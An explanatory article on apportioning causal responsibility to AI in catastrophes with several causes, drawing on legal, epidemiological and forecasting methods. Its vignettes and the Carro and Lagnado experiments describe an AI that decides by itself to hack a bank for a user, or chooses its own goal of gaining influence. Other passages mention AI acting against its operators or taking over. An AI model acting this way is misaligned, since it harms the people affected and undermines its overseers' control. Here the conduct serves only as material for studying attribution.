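# How much of a catastrophe to attribute to AI when several causes interact

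## How one disaster can have several causes, and where AI comes in

Causal attribution means deciding which events, conditions or agents brought about an outcome and, in some uses, how much each contributed. Epidemiologists do it when they study how much smoking contributes to cancer, courts do it before they order anyone to pay for an injury, and investigators do it after a plane crash. Researchers who assess catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have to do it too, usually for disasters that have not happened yet. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many of these risks combine several causal pathways or fit no single category.

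In a hypothetical crisis between two nuclear-armed states, one state uses an AI decision-support system that sorts sensor data and recommends a response. The system has cut the time between a warning and a decision from twenty minutes to five. An officer mistakes an exercise for an attack, nobody has time to check, and the state launches. A risk assessor who counts AI and nuclear war as separate categories must decide whether to attribute this disaster to AI, and if so, whether to attribute all of it.

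The story is made up, but people who study nuclear risk worry about the mechanism. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, examined military AI not connected to nuclear weapons and concluded that it could still make nuclear escalation more likely. Faster systems leave less time for decisions. Officers may also show automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without scrutiny. SIPRI contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who chose not to report what turned out to be a false alarm. The danger is greater for states such as Russia and the United States, which keep missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning. SIPRI leaves open whether AI adds new risks of escalation, worsens old ones or changes how escalation works.

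### Necessary and sufficient causes

A cause is necessary for an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it is enough on its own to bring the outcome about. Few causes of complicated outcomes are both. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses a light switch as its first example. Besides the switch, the light needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb. People credit the switch because it usually acts last, and they notice the wiring only when it fails.

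A "sufficient cause" is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces an outcome, and each condition in the set is a component cause. For disasters, the equivalent is a route, a set of events that together are enough to produce the disaster. One outcome can have many routes. One person may break a hip because of an old head injury that spoiled their balance, an icy path, the wrong shoes and a missing handrail, while other people break their hips with none of these.

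So a factor can be neither necessary nor sufficient in general and still be necessary in a particular case. AI is not necessary for nuclear war, which was possible long before such systems existed, and it is not sufficient, since a decision-support system does not start a war in a quiet year. In the crisis above, though, it may have been necessary. Rothman and Greenland conclude from this that blocking any one component prevents every case that depended on it, even if nobody has identified the others.

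The but-for test is the usual way to check whether a factor was necessary on a given occasion. A factor passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. This is the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and injury law. Suppose twenty minutes would have been enough for someone to notice the officer's mistake. Then the AI system passes the test. So does the mistake, and so does the crisis, because in calmer times nobody would have launched on one warning. The test therefore counts all three as causes but gives no way to rank them.

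People intuitively rank some causes above others. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants' causal judgements shifted with how much agency the AI had. When the researchers split the system into a language model and a tool that acted, participants judged the tool more causal. If that pattern carries over to military systems, people will tend to underrate the causal role of an AI that only speeds up what others do.

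### When causes combine, and when either would do

Factors interact when their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. Drinking alone adds 2 cases to the baseline of 1 and smoking alone adds 3, so without interaction the rate for people who do both would be 6. The other 6 cases occur only when people both smoke and drink. Each of those cases counts as due to smoking and also as due to drinking, which is why the percentages that epidemiologists assign to separate factors can total more than 100.

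Causes can interact even when they occur years apart, as the head injury and the ice do in the hip example. Similarly, a decision to buy software can interact with a crisis that nobody foresaw when the contract was signed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that assessors who study each danger in isolation can miss such interactions, along with shared causes that make several safeguards fail at once. They also point out that military errors, cyber incidents and economic shocks all happen without advanced AI. The assessor therefore has to establish how AI changes their likelihood, scale, speed or controllability.

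The but-for test can handle causes that interact, but it fails under overdetermination, where two causes are each enough alone. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) models a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and an arsonist's match. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, removing either one prevents the fire, so both pass the test. If either is enough and both occur, the forest still burns when one is removed, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

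Lawyers illustrate the same puzzle with two hunters who independently shoot the same person at the same moment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Tony Honoré describes a popular solution, the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened without it. Lightning and dry wood together are enough for a fire, but dry wood alone is not, so the lightning counts as a cause whatever the arsonist did. The arsonist's match counts as a cause by the same reasoning.

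This matters for AI when AI systems do the same job as each other or as people. Suppose an AI warning system and a human analyst independently raise the same false alarm, and either alarm would have prompted a launch. An assessor who applies the but-for test to each error separately would conclude that neither caused the war. If the alarms came instead from two companies' AI systems, the assessor would likewise conclude that neither company caused it.

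To say that a set of conditions was enough to cause an outcome, one needs reliable generalisations about what follows from what. Critics quoted by Honoré think these hardly exist outside inorganic physics. Disease does not conform to them, and human decisions conform even less. We can judge whether lightning and dry wood were enough to start a fire, but judging whether a crisis and a false alarm were enough for a president to launch nuclear weapons is closer to guesswork. The but-for test requires a similar guess about whether the president would have launched without the false alarm.

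Pre-emption is a different case. Suppose someone swallows a lethal dose of poison but dies of a wound before the poison works. Only the wound caused the death, even though the poison would have been fatal. Likewise, an AI system that was about to fail disastrously contributes nothing to a disaster that human error causes the day before.

### Cause, blame and liability

A factor's causal contribution is the part it played in bringing about an outcome. This is distinct from moral blame and legal liability, though arguments about "AI responsibility" often confuse the three. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate four meanings of "responsible": being a cause, having the duties of a role, being legally liable, and being morally answerable. On their account, an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but only people and institutions can be liable or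 blameworthy.

Porter and colleagues describe a collision at sea. A remote operator sees that a crewless ship is on course to hit another vessel, but the connection drops before the operator can send a command. The ship switches to autonomous control. Salt on its cameras and heavy rain keep it from detecting the other vessel, and several people die. The operator's missing command belongs to a set of conditions sufficient for the collision, so it is a cause by the NESS test. But the operator had no control over it, so Porter and colleagues see no reason to blame the operator. They instead ask about the moral responsibility of whoever failed to maintain the cameras, and of whoever pressured the maintainers to save time or money.

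Halpern uses a firing squad to distinguish cause from blame. Ten marksmen fire, but only one has live ammunition, and none knows which. Only the marksman with live ammunition caused the death, but given what each knew when he fired, all ten have the same degree of blame, one tenth. Liability can also differ from causation. An employer may have to pay for harm that an employee caused, and someone who breaks a contract may be liable even if the breach did no tangible harm.

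An assessor who attributes a war to AI is therefore making a claim about causes. That claim does not establish that a developer is guilty or excuse the officer who misread the warning.

### Explaining a past event and estimating a future risk

Whether something can cause a harm and whether it caused a particular case of that harm are also separate questions, and they call for different evidence. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) explains the difference through a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused the diabetes of particular women. The court held that they had not established the first claim for the three lower doses, though it was open to argument for the highest. They also failed to establish the second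 claim in the two test cases.

A woman deciding whether to take the drug needs to know her chance of diabetes if she takes it and her chance if she does not. Good data can supply both, at least in principle. A woman who took the drug and developed diabetes has a harder question, which is whether the drug caused it. The answer depends on what would have happened to her without the drug, which nobody observed. Dawid and Musio argue that data can narrow the range of answers to her question but cannot, in general, settle it.

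Inquiries into past disasters are in the position of the woman who fell ill, while a government deciding whether to install a decision-support system is like the woman who has not started the treatment. The government can ask how the chance of war differs with and without the system. The question "How much of the risk is AI risk?" mixes the two positions awkwardly. It concerns the future, but it asks the assessor to imagine possible disasters and attribute each one. Some of the disagreement between the methods comes from this mixture, because a person who only wants to choose between policies can often do without the attribution.

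### Trigger, amplifier, weakened safeguard

One way AI can contribute to a disaster is as the trigger, which starts the harmful sequence or carries it out. Sienicki and Sienicki count a risk as AI-driven when a system's own decisions contribute substantially to the harm, which requires that the system can act on the world and that safeguards fail to stop it. In the nuclear case, this would mean giving AI the launch decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats that as a real possibility and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launches, though it grants that delegating to AI might also make decisions more rational. Others doubt that AI will be the trigger. Lora Saalman of SIPRI called AI technologies "enablers" and thought them unlikely to set off nuclear use, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*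 argues that such use will always result from politics and war.

AI acts as an amplifier when it makes an existing danger more likely or more severe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) hypothesizes that already documented effects of AI act this way. A risk factor, in this sense, makes a catastrophe more likely without necessarily being its direct cause. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) gives the example of advanced AI setting off an arms race that contributes to instability or conflict between states.

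AI can also weaken a safeguard. Michael Moore, who wrote the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation in law, discusses a legal parallel called "double prevention", as when someone stops a lifeguard from saving a drowning swimmer. Courts often treat the person who held the lifeguard back as a cause of the death, though they sometimes class similar conduct as merely allowing harm, in which case they usually do not impose liability. An AI system is in much the same position if it produced neither the crisis nor the officer's mistake but removed the fifteen minutes in which a colleague would have caught that mistake.

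These roles overlap in practice. The system in the opening story weakened a safeguard by cutting the time for checking, and it would also have been an amplifier if its recommendations had made the officer more alarmed.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the disagreements easier to follow. Suppose the total risk of some disaster is 10 in 1,000 over a fixed period, and the disaster can happen in three ways.

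| Route | What it takes | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous route | An AI system acts against its operators | 2 in 1,000 |
| Joint route | AI-shortened decisions, a political crisis and human error, all together | 5 in 1,000 |
| No-AI route | A political crisis and human error, without AI | 3 in 1,000 |

If the same period were run a thousand times, the disaster would happen in 10 of the runs. In the joint route, a slower process would have caught the error. In the no-AI route, the crisis and the error are enough to cause the disaster by themselves.

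Each disaster is assumed to come about by only one route, so the total is the sum of the three figures, 10. If routes could coincide, the sum would count some disasters twice. The assumption also excludes overdetermined disasters, which do occur in real life.

Most of the argument is over the joint route, on which there are five main positions. Some people attribute a disaster to AI only when AI was the direct cause, meaning the last event or agent in the chain, with no free choice between it and the harm. Others count every disaster that would not have happened without AI, however many other causes were also needed. A third group divides each disaster among its causes, in shares that sum to 100 per cent. Engineers who use fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine, map the routes and rank the measures that would reduce the total risk. Many accident researchers explain how the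 whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions failed, and decline to divide the responsibility at all.

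## Counting AI only when it is the direct cause

On the narrowest of the five positions, AI has to be the direct cause, so only the autonomous route in the worked example counts as an AI disaster. That route accounts for 2 in 1,000 of the total risk of 10 in 1,000, so 20% of the risk is attributed to AI. The other 8 in 1,000 are attributed to politics and human error, including the 5 from the joint route, where an officer still chose to launch.

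People who count AI only when it is the direct cause can still accept that AI mattered in the joint route. They want to list each disaster under exactly one cause, and a government comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war has a practical reason to want the same. Under the but-for test, the joint route's 5 would be counted three times, under AI, the political crisis and human error, so the figures for all the causes would add up to more than the chance of a disaster. Under the direct-cause rule, they add up to 10, which is the chance of a disaster.

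The rule also works in cases of pre-emption. If an AI system launches missiles on its own an hour before a general would have ordered the same launch, the system is still the direct cause of the war, even though it fails the but-for test because the war would have happened anyway.

Then there is the matter of checking. Somebody eventually has to judge whether a forecast came true, and logs and witnesses can often settle who or what gave an order. It is much harder to find out what a president would have done with another fifteen minutes. (Nobody will be around to settle a question about human extinction, but forecasters still need to know what they are forecasting.)

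### Lists of risks by source

Researchers often sort catastrophes by where they come from. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* separates exogenous threats, such as an asteroid impact, from those that people create, such as war. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a series of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about how likely an extreme disaster is and what might cause it. In response to one of these questions, forecasters in late 2025 gave a 27% chance that a global catastrophe, if one happens, will be due to an AI failure.

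Catastrophes are harder to sort by cause when AI is in the background of all of them. According to Techopedia, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly "mess up" its future within a decade of building powerful AI. That was made up of 22% for an AI takeover, a further 9% for extinction, and 15% for messing up in some other way during a period of accelerated technological change. Only the takeover would clearly count as directly caused by AI, and AI might bring about the harms in the 15% just by speeding up everything else.

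The direct-cause rule would exclude some of what is usually classed as AI risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four categories: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. An assessor applying the rule would count catastrophes caused by rogue AIs but exclude much of the malicious use, because in those cases a person chose the harm.

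Lists by source also tend to mix the things that kill people, such as nuclear weapons and pathogens, with the agents that might use them, which is usually AI's role. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a researcher at RAND, the American policy institute, looked at how AI might wipe out humanity, and the routes involved nuclear weapons and pathogens. If an AI fires a nuclear missile, the deaths could be counted under either AI or nuclear weapons. The direct-cause rule does not settle which, since strictly speaking the last event in the chain is the explosion. The assessor needs a further convention, such as attributing the catastrophe to the last agent that could have acted differently.

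### What counted as "due to AI" in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting, tried to settle such questions of attribution in advance. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers to humanity over the rest of the century. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

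Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that participants estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers counted extinction as due to AI if AI was "the direct or proximate cause of the deaths", according to *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later FRI study that reused the definition. That covered any event that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without AI's substantial involvement in the year before it.

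So the tournament did not use the direct-cause rule, although its results look like a list by source. If the disaster in the worked example were extinction, the joint route would count under the tournament's definition, even though the officer made a choice, because an AI system was in use when the officer made the mistake and a slower process would have caught it. A forecaster who believed the invented numbers should have answered 7 in 1,000, and one who answered 2 in 1,000 would have misread the question.

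The definition still excludes some harm that AI might cause. If rivalry over AI ruined relations between two states, and they fought a war five years after the rivalry ended, with AI playing no part in the fighting, that war would fall outside the one-year limit. People could also disagree about whether "substantial" covers a system that was present but made little difference.

The organisers defined deaths from nuclear weapons with the same but-for test and the same year. A nuclear war that an AI system helped to start, and that killed enough people, would therefore count under both questions. For catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, Hadshar lists superforecasters' median estimates of 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for biological causes and 0.05% for causes outside human control. These add up to about 8%, and the median was 9.05% when the institute asked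 about the total separately. The near match is not evidence that the forecasters kept their categories apart, because medians of separate questions need not sum and the list leaves out some dangers.

The median forecast for extinction due to AI by 2100 was 3% among the 29 AI experts who answered and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. For a catastrophe due to AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Both groups used the same definition, so its wording cannot explain the gap unless they read it differently. The makeup of the groups may matter more. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, according to a passage from the full report quoted by readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

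Participants stopped updating these numbers on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute later scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

### Ord's one in ten

The best-known single estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned AI" over the next century at about one in ten. People often cite it alongside the tournament's figures, as Hadshar does.

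| Source of risk | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| All sources | 1% | 16.67% |

Some of the difference comes from which outcomes are counted. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a permanent dystopia that most people survive. Hadshar therefore warns that the two columns are not directly comparable. FRI tried to stay close to Ord's definition in later work. But in a forum comment collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Josh Rosenberg of the institute recalls that after several expert interviews the team still had no satisfying way to decide when an "unrecoverable dystopia" had arrived, or when humanity had lost its potential.

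Ord's one-in-ten estimate is for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with what people want. On a literal reading, it leaves out a war that people start with AI's help and a dictatorship that stays in power by using obedient AI. Ord treats some indirect dangers separately, as risk factors. But the estimate often circulates as Ord's figure for AI risk in general, and Hadshar's table lists it in a row labelled simply "AI", next to forecasts that counted any extinction in which AI was a necessary part. If the literal reading is right, Ord's figure covers more outcomes than the tournament's but fewer ways of reaching them. Converting one figure into the other would require knowing how much of the risk comes from AI combined with other causes.

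The counting rule could matter a lot when comparing AI with nuclear weapons. In the table, Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters' is about five times theirs. This contradicts Hadshar's statement that they agree on the ratios between risks but disagree on their size. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement made the same calculation. If Ord counts AI-assisted nuclear wars as nuclear, and the superforecasters counted them under both headings, the two ratios do not compare the same things.

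People's estimates of AI risk can change a lot depending on how the outcome is defined. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. When asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over 1,000 years, the groups gave 40% and 30%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The time horizon changed along with the wording, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the agreement. Still, part of the apparent disagreement about AI was about whether a particular outcome would happen by a particular date.

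### The answer depends on who acted last

The main objection to the direct-cause rule is that a small change to the last step can determine whether a disaster counts as caused by AI. In the worked example, the autonomous route carries a 2 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The government could respond by requiring an officer to confirm each action the system recommends. If the officers approve every recommendation, because they trust the system or have no time to check it, the chance of disaster does not change. But because a person now makes the final choice, this route no longer counts toward AI's share of the risk, which falls from 20% to zero.

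Counting only direct causes can also raise AI's share. Suppose the missiles in the joint route launch automatically after five minutes unless someone objects, and that this makes a launch no more likely than before. The officer makes the same mistake under the same time pressure, but the system now performs the last act, so AI's share rises from 2 to 7 out of 10. The government in the first case could report that it had eliminated AI risk, and the one in the second would seem to have more than tripled it, although neither would have changed the danger.

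A defender of the rule might answer that the officer's approval was not a free choice. Someone with five minutes, bad information and a confident recommendation from the AI is in no position to decide, so the AI still counts as the direct cause. This is a reasonable view of the officer, but it requires the assessor to judge how much time and information would have made the choice free, and what the officer would then have done. Avoiding such guesses was one of the main reasons for adopting the rule.

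Despite this objection, the rule still counts each disaster only once, so its totals add up. They measure how often AI systems are the last to act before a disaster, which is useful for anyone worried about systems escaping human control, but they are a poor measure of how much safer the world would be without AI.

### How people pick out a cause

Defenders of the rule can also claim that it fits what people ordinarily mean by "caused by". Experiments support this only in part. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by Carro and Lagnado, reviews earlier work and reports that people usually judge events closer to an outcome to be more of a cause. But this preference nearly disappears when someone earlier in the chain broke a norm and the later person did not. People are also more likely to treat free and deliberate human acts as causes than natural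 events, and intended or foreseeable acts than accidents.

Carro and Lagnado gave online participants in Britain and the United States a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank and steals millions of dollars after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much Brown and the AI each caused the theft, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the theft would have been without Brown and without the AI, which is a graded version of the but-for test. Each rating had its own scale, so the scores for Brown and the AI did not have to add up to 100.

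In the basic version, Brown tells the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack the bank. The 50 participants rated the AI 80.4 for causality and 78.4 for blame, compared with 42.2 and 45 for Brown. This fits the direct-cause rule, but the AI was closest to the theft, chose the means and broke the law, so we cannot tell from this result which of these mattered. In the participants' explanations, about 26% of responses mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy, and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

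The researchers then varied how much the AI decided. In one version, Brown explicitly orders the AI to break into accounts at that bank. The AI still does all the hacking, but participants now rated Brown as much more of a cause (82) than the AI (62.2), even though their estimates of how likely the theft would have been without each of them did not differ significantly. In a third version, the AI also picks the goal, after working out that money would bring it influence. This made no significant difference compared with an AI that picked only the means.

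In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The table gives the mean causality ratings, rounded.

| Who decided, and who hacked | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human set the goal, AI chose to hack and did it | 42 | 80 |
| Human ordered the hacking, AI did it | 82 | 62 |
| AI set the goal and the means, and did it | 48 | 78 |
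| AI set the goal, human chose to hack and did it | 93 | 27 |
| AI ordered the hacking, human did it | 84 | 56 |

The two rows in which one party simply follows the other's orders fit the rule poorly. Participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI whether the human gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as having little autonomy and so treat it as an instrument, whereas a human can refuse an order. Work they cite on human-only chains found the usual pattern, in which the person who carried out the act was judged more of a cause than the person who ordered it.

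To apply the definition of a direct cause, an assessor has to decide whether an AI's decision counts as a "free choice". If it does, the AI is the direct cause in every story where it does the hacking, and a terrorist who orders an AI to build a weapon has caused nothing directly. If it does not, the terrorist is the direct cause, but so is Brown in the basic story, who only asked for money. Participants avoided both results by looking at who had chosen the harmful means, which is a workable rule but a different one from asking who acted last.

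Other variations changed the ratings without changing what the user did. Carro and Lagnado added the company that built the AI. The company had either skipped testing or found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants judged the company to be about as much of a cause as the user when the user had ordered the hacking, and about as much as the AI when the AI had chosen it. The company was far removed from the theft, but it had broken a norm. Adding it barely affected the AI's rating but lowered the user's, significantly so when the AI chose to hack.

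Splitting the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted had a similar effect. In the version where the AI chose the means, the tool scored 78.4 and the model 68.7, while the user's score for their part in the theft fell from 50.9 to 25. The user's request was the same, and participants were free to give everyone a high score.

Studies of automated vehicles have mixed results on whether people blame the human or the machine more. According to Carro and Lagnado, Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025) found that people blame the human less than the system. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about pedestrians killed by cars under the shared control of a human and a machine. When only one of the two made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whichever it was. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. A disaster on the joint route resembles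 that last case more than Brown's bank, since the officer's mistake is obvious and the AI's contribution is a shortage of time. If the pattern carries over, people asked what caused the war would tend to name the officer.

Findings from other studies also conflict. Carro and Lagnado cite work in which people held AI systems more responsible than humans for everyday joint tasks, a healthcare study that found roughly equal judgements, and an agricultural study in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. These differences probably depend partly on which parties the researchers put in the story and on who broke a rule. All the findings come from people's reactions to short fictional cases, and the bank experiments used only participants from two rich countries. None of the studies involved a catastrophe that kills millions, which people might judge quite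 differently.

### When nobody says what "caused by AI" means

Few public estimates come with a definition as careful as the tournament's. Much of the current argument is about "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It adds that some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction and Elon Musk's of up to 20%. Figures like these usually reach the public without any rule for catastrophes with several causes.

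News reports can unintentionally change the cause that an estimate covers. Gizmodo's article on a survey of AI researchers is headlined *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, but its text gives 5% as the chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity. The headline would include extinction through a war that people fought with AI's help, while the wording in the text would not.

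The institute that wrote the tournament's definition did not always include one in its questions. After the tournament it asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap systems that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070, and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100. The question did not mention AI as the cause. Hadshar nonetheless lists the answers as "AI extinction risk", and notes that the superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%. Some of that rise is surely due to the assumption about AI, but part of it may come from asking about extinction in general, because the superforecasters had also given 1% for extinction from all causes together.

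Small differences in wording can include or exclude catastrophes in which AI is one of several causes. On Metaculus, forecasters in late 2025 gave an 80% chance to an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032 that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. "Precipitated" would allow a long chain of human mistakes after the AI's, but "malfunction" would exclude the war in the nuclear example, because the decision-support system that contributed to it worked as its makers intended. A separate Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024), stood at 2% among 76 forecasters. Its title uses only the word "cause", so anyone who sees the figure without the fine print has to guess what that covers.

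Another question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, is on the prediction market Manifold. Its creator tried to draw the line by who was in charge. An incident does not count if people only use AI as a tool, but it does if they start a campaign that an AI largely runs. The creator later added that an AI research assistant does not qualify, but that a disaster ordered by a human does if the human leaves the planning to the AI. Carro and Lagnado's participants leaned the other way in the matching story. When Brown ordered the break-in and left the AI to find a way in, they saw him as the greater cause. On the Manifold question, anything in between resolves as "not applicable", which voids all bets. That may be fair to people betting, but it leaves out the cases that a risk assessor most needs to classify.

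Members of the public are probably the most sensitive to wording. According to the discussion of FRI's announcement, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds rather than percentages. That experiment concerned how numbers are expressed, and experts with settled views may be much less sensitive. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that everyone behind a survey's median answered the same question.

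Suppose all the respondents to a survey accept the worked example's invented figures. Those who take "caused by AI" to mean that an AI acted last will answer 0.2%, and those who use the tournament's definition will answer 0.7%. The published answers will look like a disagreement about how dangerous AI is, although the respondents differ only on the definition. A survey could avoid this by asking for the probabilities of the autonomous and joint routes separately and letting readers decide whether to add them.

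## Counting every disaster that would not have happened without AI

Most diseases need several causes at once, so epidemiologists decided long ago how to count cases that resemble the joint route. They usually count a case under every factor without which it would not have happened. For AI, this means applying the but-for test and ignoring who acted last. In the worked example, an assessor using this method attributes 7 in 1,000 of the risk to AI, the same as under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

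### Causes as slices of a pie

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published the model behind this practice in 1976. Epidemiologists draw each sufficient cause as a pie and its component causes as slices, and a person falls ill when one pie is complete. Most diseases have several possible pies, and a slice such as smoking can appear in one, some or all of them. Removing a slice prevents the cases caused by pies that contain it, or delays them until another pie is complete. Cases from the other pies still occur. If every pie contains the slice, removing it prevents the disease entirely.

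Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, connect Rothman's components with the philosopher J. L. Mackie's INUS conditions. An INUS condition is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the outcome. AI in the joint route fits this definition.

The example does not quite fit Rothman's sets. The joint route consists of AI, a crisis and a human error, while the no-AI route needs only the crisis and the error. If a crisis and an error are always enough, AI is unnecessary in the joint route, and Rothman's sets cannot include unnecessary causes. The example works only if there are two kinds of error, one that a colleague with fifteen more minutes would catch and one that nobody would catch however long they had. An assessor has to tell these apart before counting any war under AI, which requires knowing at least as much about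 the officers as about the software.

### Relative risk and the attributable fraction

Epidemiologists rarely know every cause of a disease, but they can estimate what removing one would do. They start with the relative risk (RR), the risk of disease among people exposed to a factor divided by the risk among unexposed people. An RR of 4 means that exposed people fall ill four times as often. If the factor causes the whole difference, one in four of the exposed people who fall ill would have done so anyway, so three quarters of their cases are attributable to the factor. In general, the attributable share is (RR − 1) / RR.

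A population usually includes some cases among unexposed people too, and the factor cannot have caused those. The attributable fraction, which is the proportion of all cases that would disappear if the factor were removed, is therefore:

**Attributable fraction = share of cases exposed × (RR − 1) / RR**

*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) defines the same quantity without the relative risk, as the difference between the risk in the whole population and the risk among unexposed people, divided by the risk in the whole population.

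The classic example of interacting causes is lung cancer among American insulation workers, who breathed in asbestos dust and often smoked. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman published the figures in 1979, from a study that recorded 276 deaths from the disease. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure* reproduces them for students.

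| Exposure | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11 |
| Asbestos only | 58 |
| Smoking only | 123 |
| Both | 602 |

The men with both exposures had a death rate of 602. If they had not smoked, their rate would have been 58, so 544 of the 602 deaths, or 90%, are attributable to smoking. If they had smoked but never worked with asbestos, their rate would have been 123, so 479 deaths, or 80%, are attributable to asbestos. The formula gives the same results. For example, smoking has an RR of 602/58, or about 10.4, among asbestos workers, and 9.4/10.4 is about 90%.

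These percentages describe only men with both exposures. If half of a group of asbestos workers smoke, about 91% of the group's lung cancer deaths will be among the smokers. Since 90% of those deaths are attributable to smoking, the fraction for the whole group is 90% of 91%, or 82%. If only one worker in ten smokes, the fraction falls to 48%, although smoking is just as dangerous to each smoker.

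### Why the percentages can add up to more than 100

The 90% and 80% add up to 170% because some deaths needed both exposures, like the cancers in the smoking and drinking example. Of the 602 deaths, about 11 would have happened with neither exposure, another 47 needed only asbestos, another 112 needed only smoking, and the remaining 432 needed both. (This split assumes that the differences in rates are causal and that neither exposure ever protects anyone.) The 432 deaths are counted under both smoking and asbestos, and the 11 are counted under neither, so the total is 602 + 432 − 11 = 1,023 attributions for 602 deaths.

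The total depends on the size of the joint effect, and some later analyses of smoking and asbestos have found a smaller joint effect than Hammond did. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* pooled 17 studies published up to 2015. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) also describes a study by Markowitz and colleagues of 2,377 North American insulators. In the table, each risk is a multiple of the risk for people with neither exposure, and the last two columns apply the formula to people with both exposures.

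| Study | Asbestos only | Smoking only | Both | Attributable to smoking | Attributable to asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's insulation workers | 5.2 | 10.9 | 53.2 | 90% | 80% |
| 17 pooled studies | 1.7 | 5.65 | 8.7 | 80% | 35% |
| Markowitz's insulators without asbestosis | 3.6 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 75% | 28% |

The percentages still add up to more than 100 in each row, but only barely in the last. Among the insulators with asbestosis (lung scarring from asbestos), smoking raised the combined risk to 36.8, far more than the sum of the separate risks. Klebe and colleagues conclude from the whole literature that multiplying the two risks usually fits the data best.

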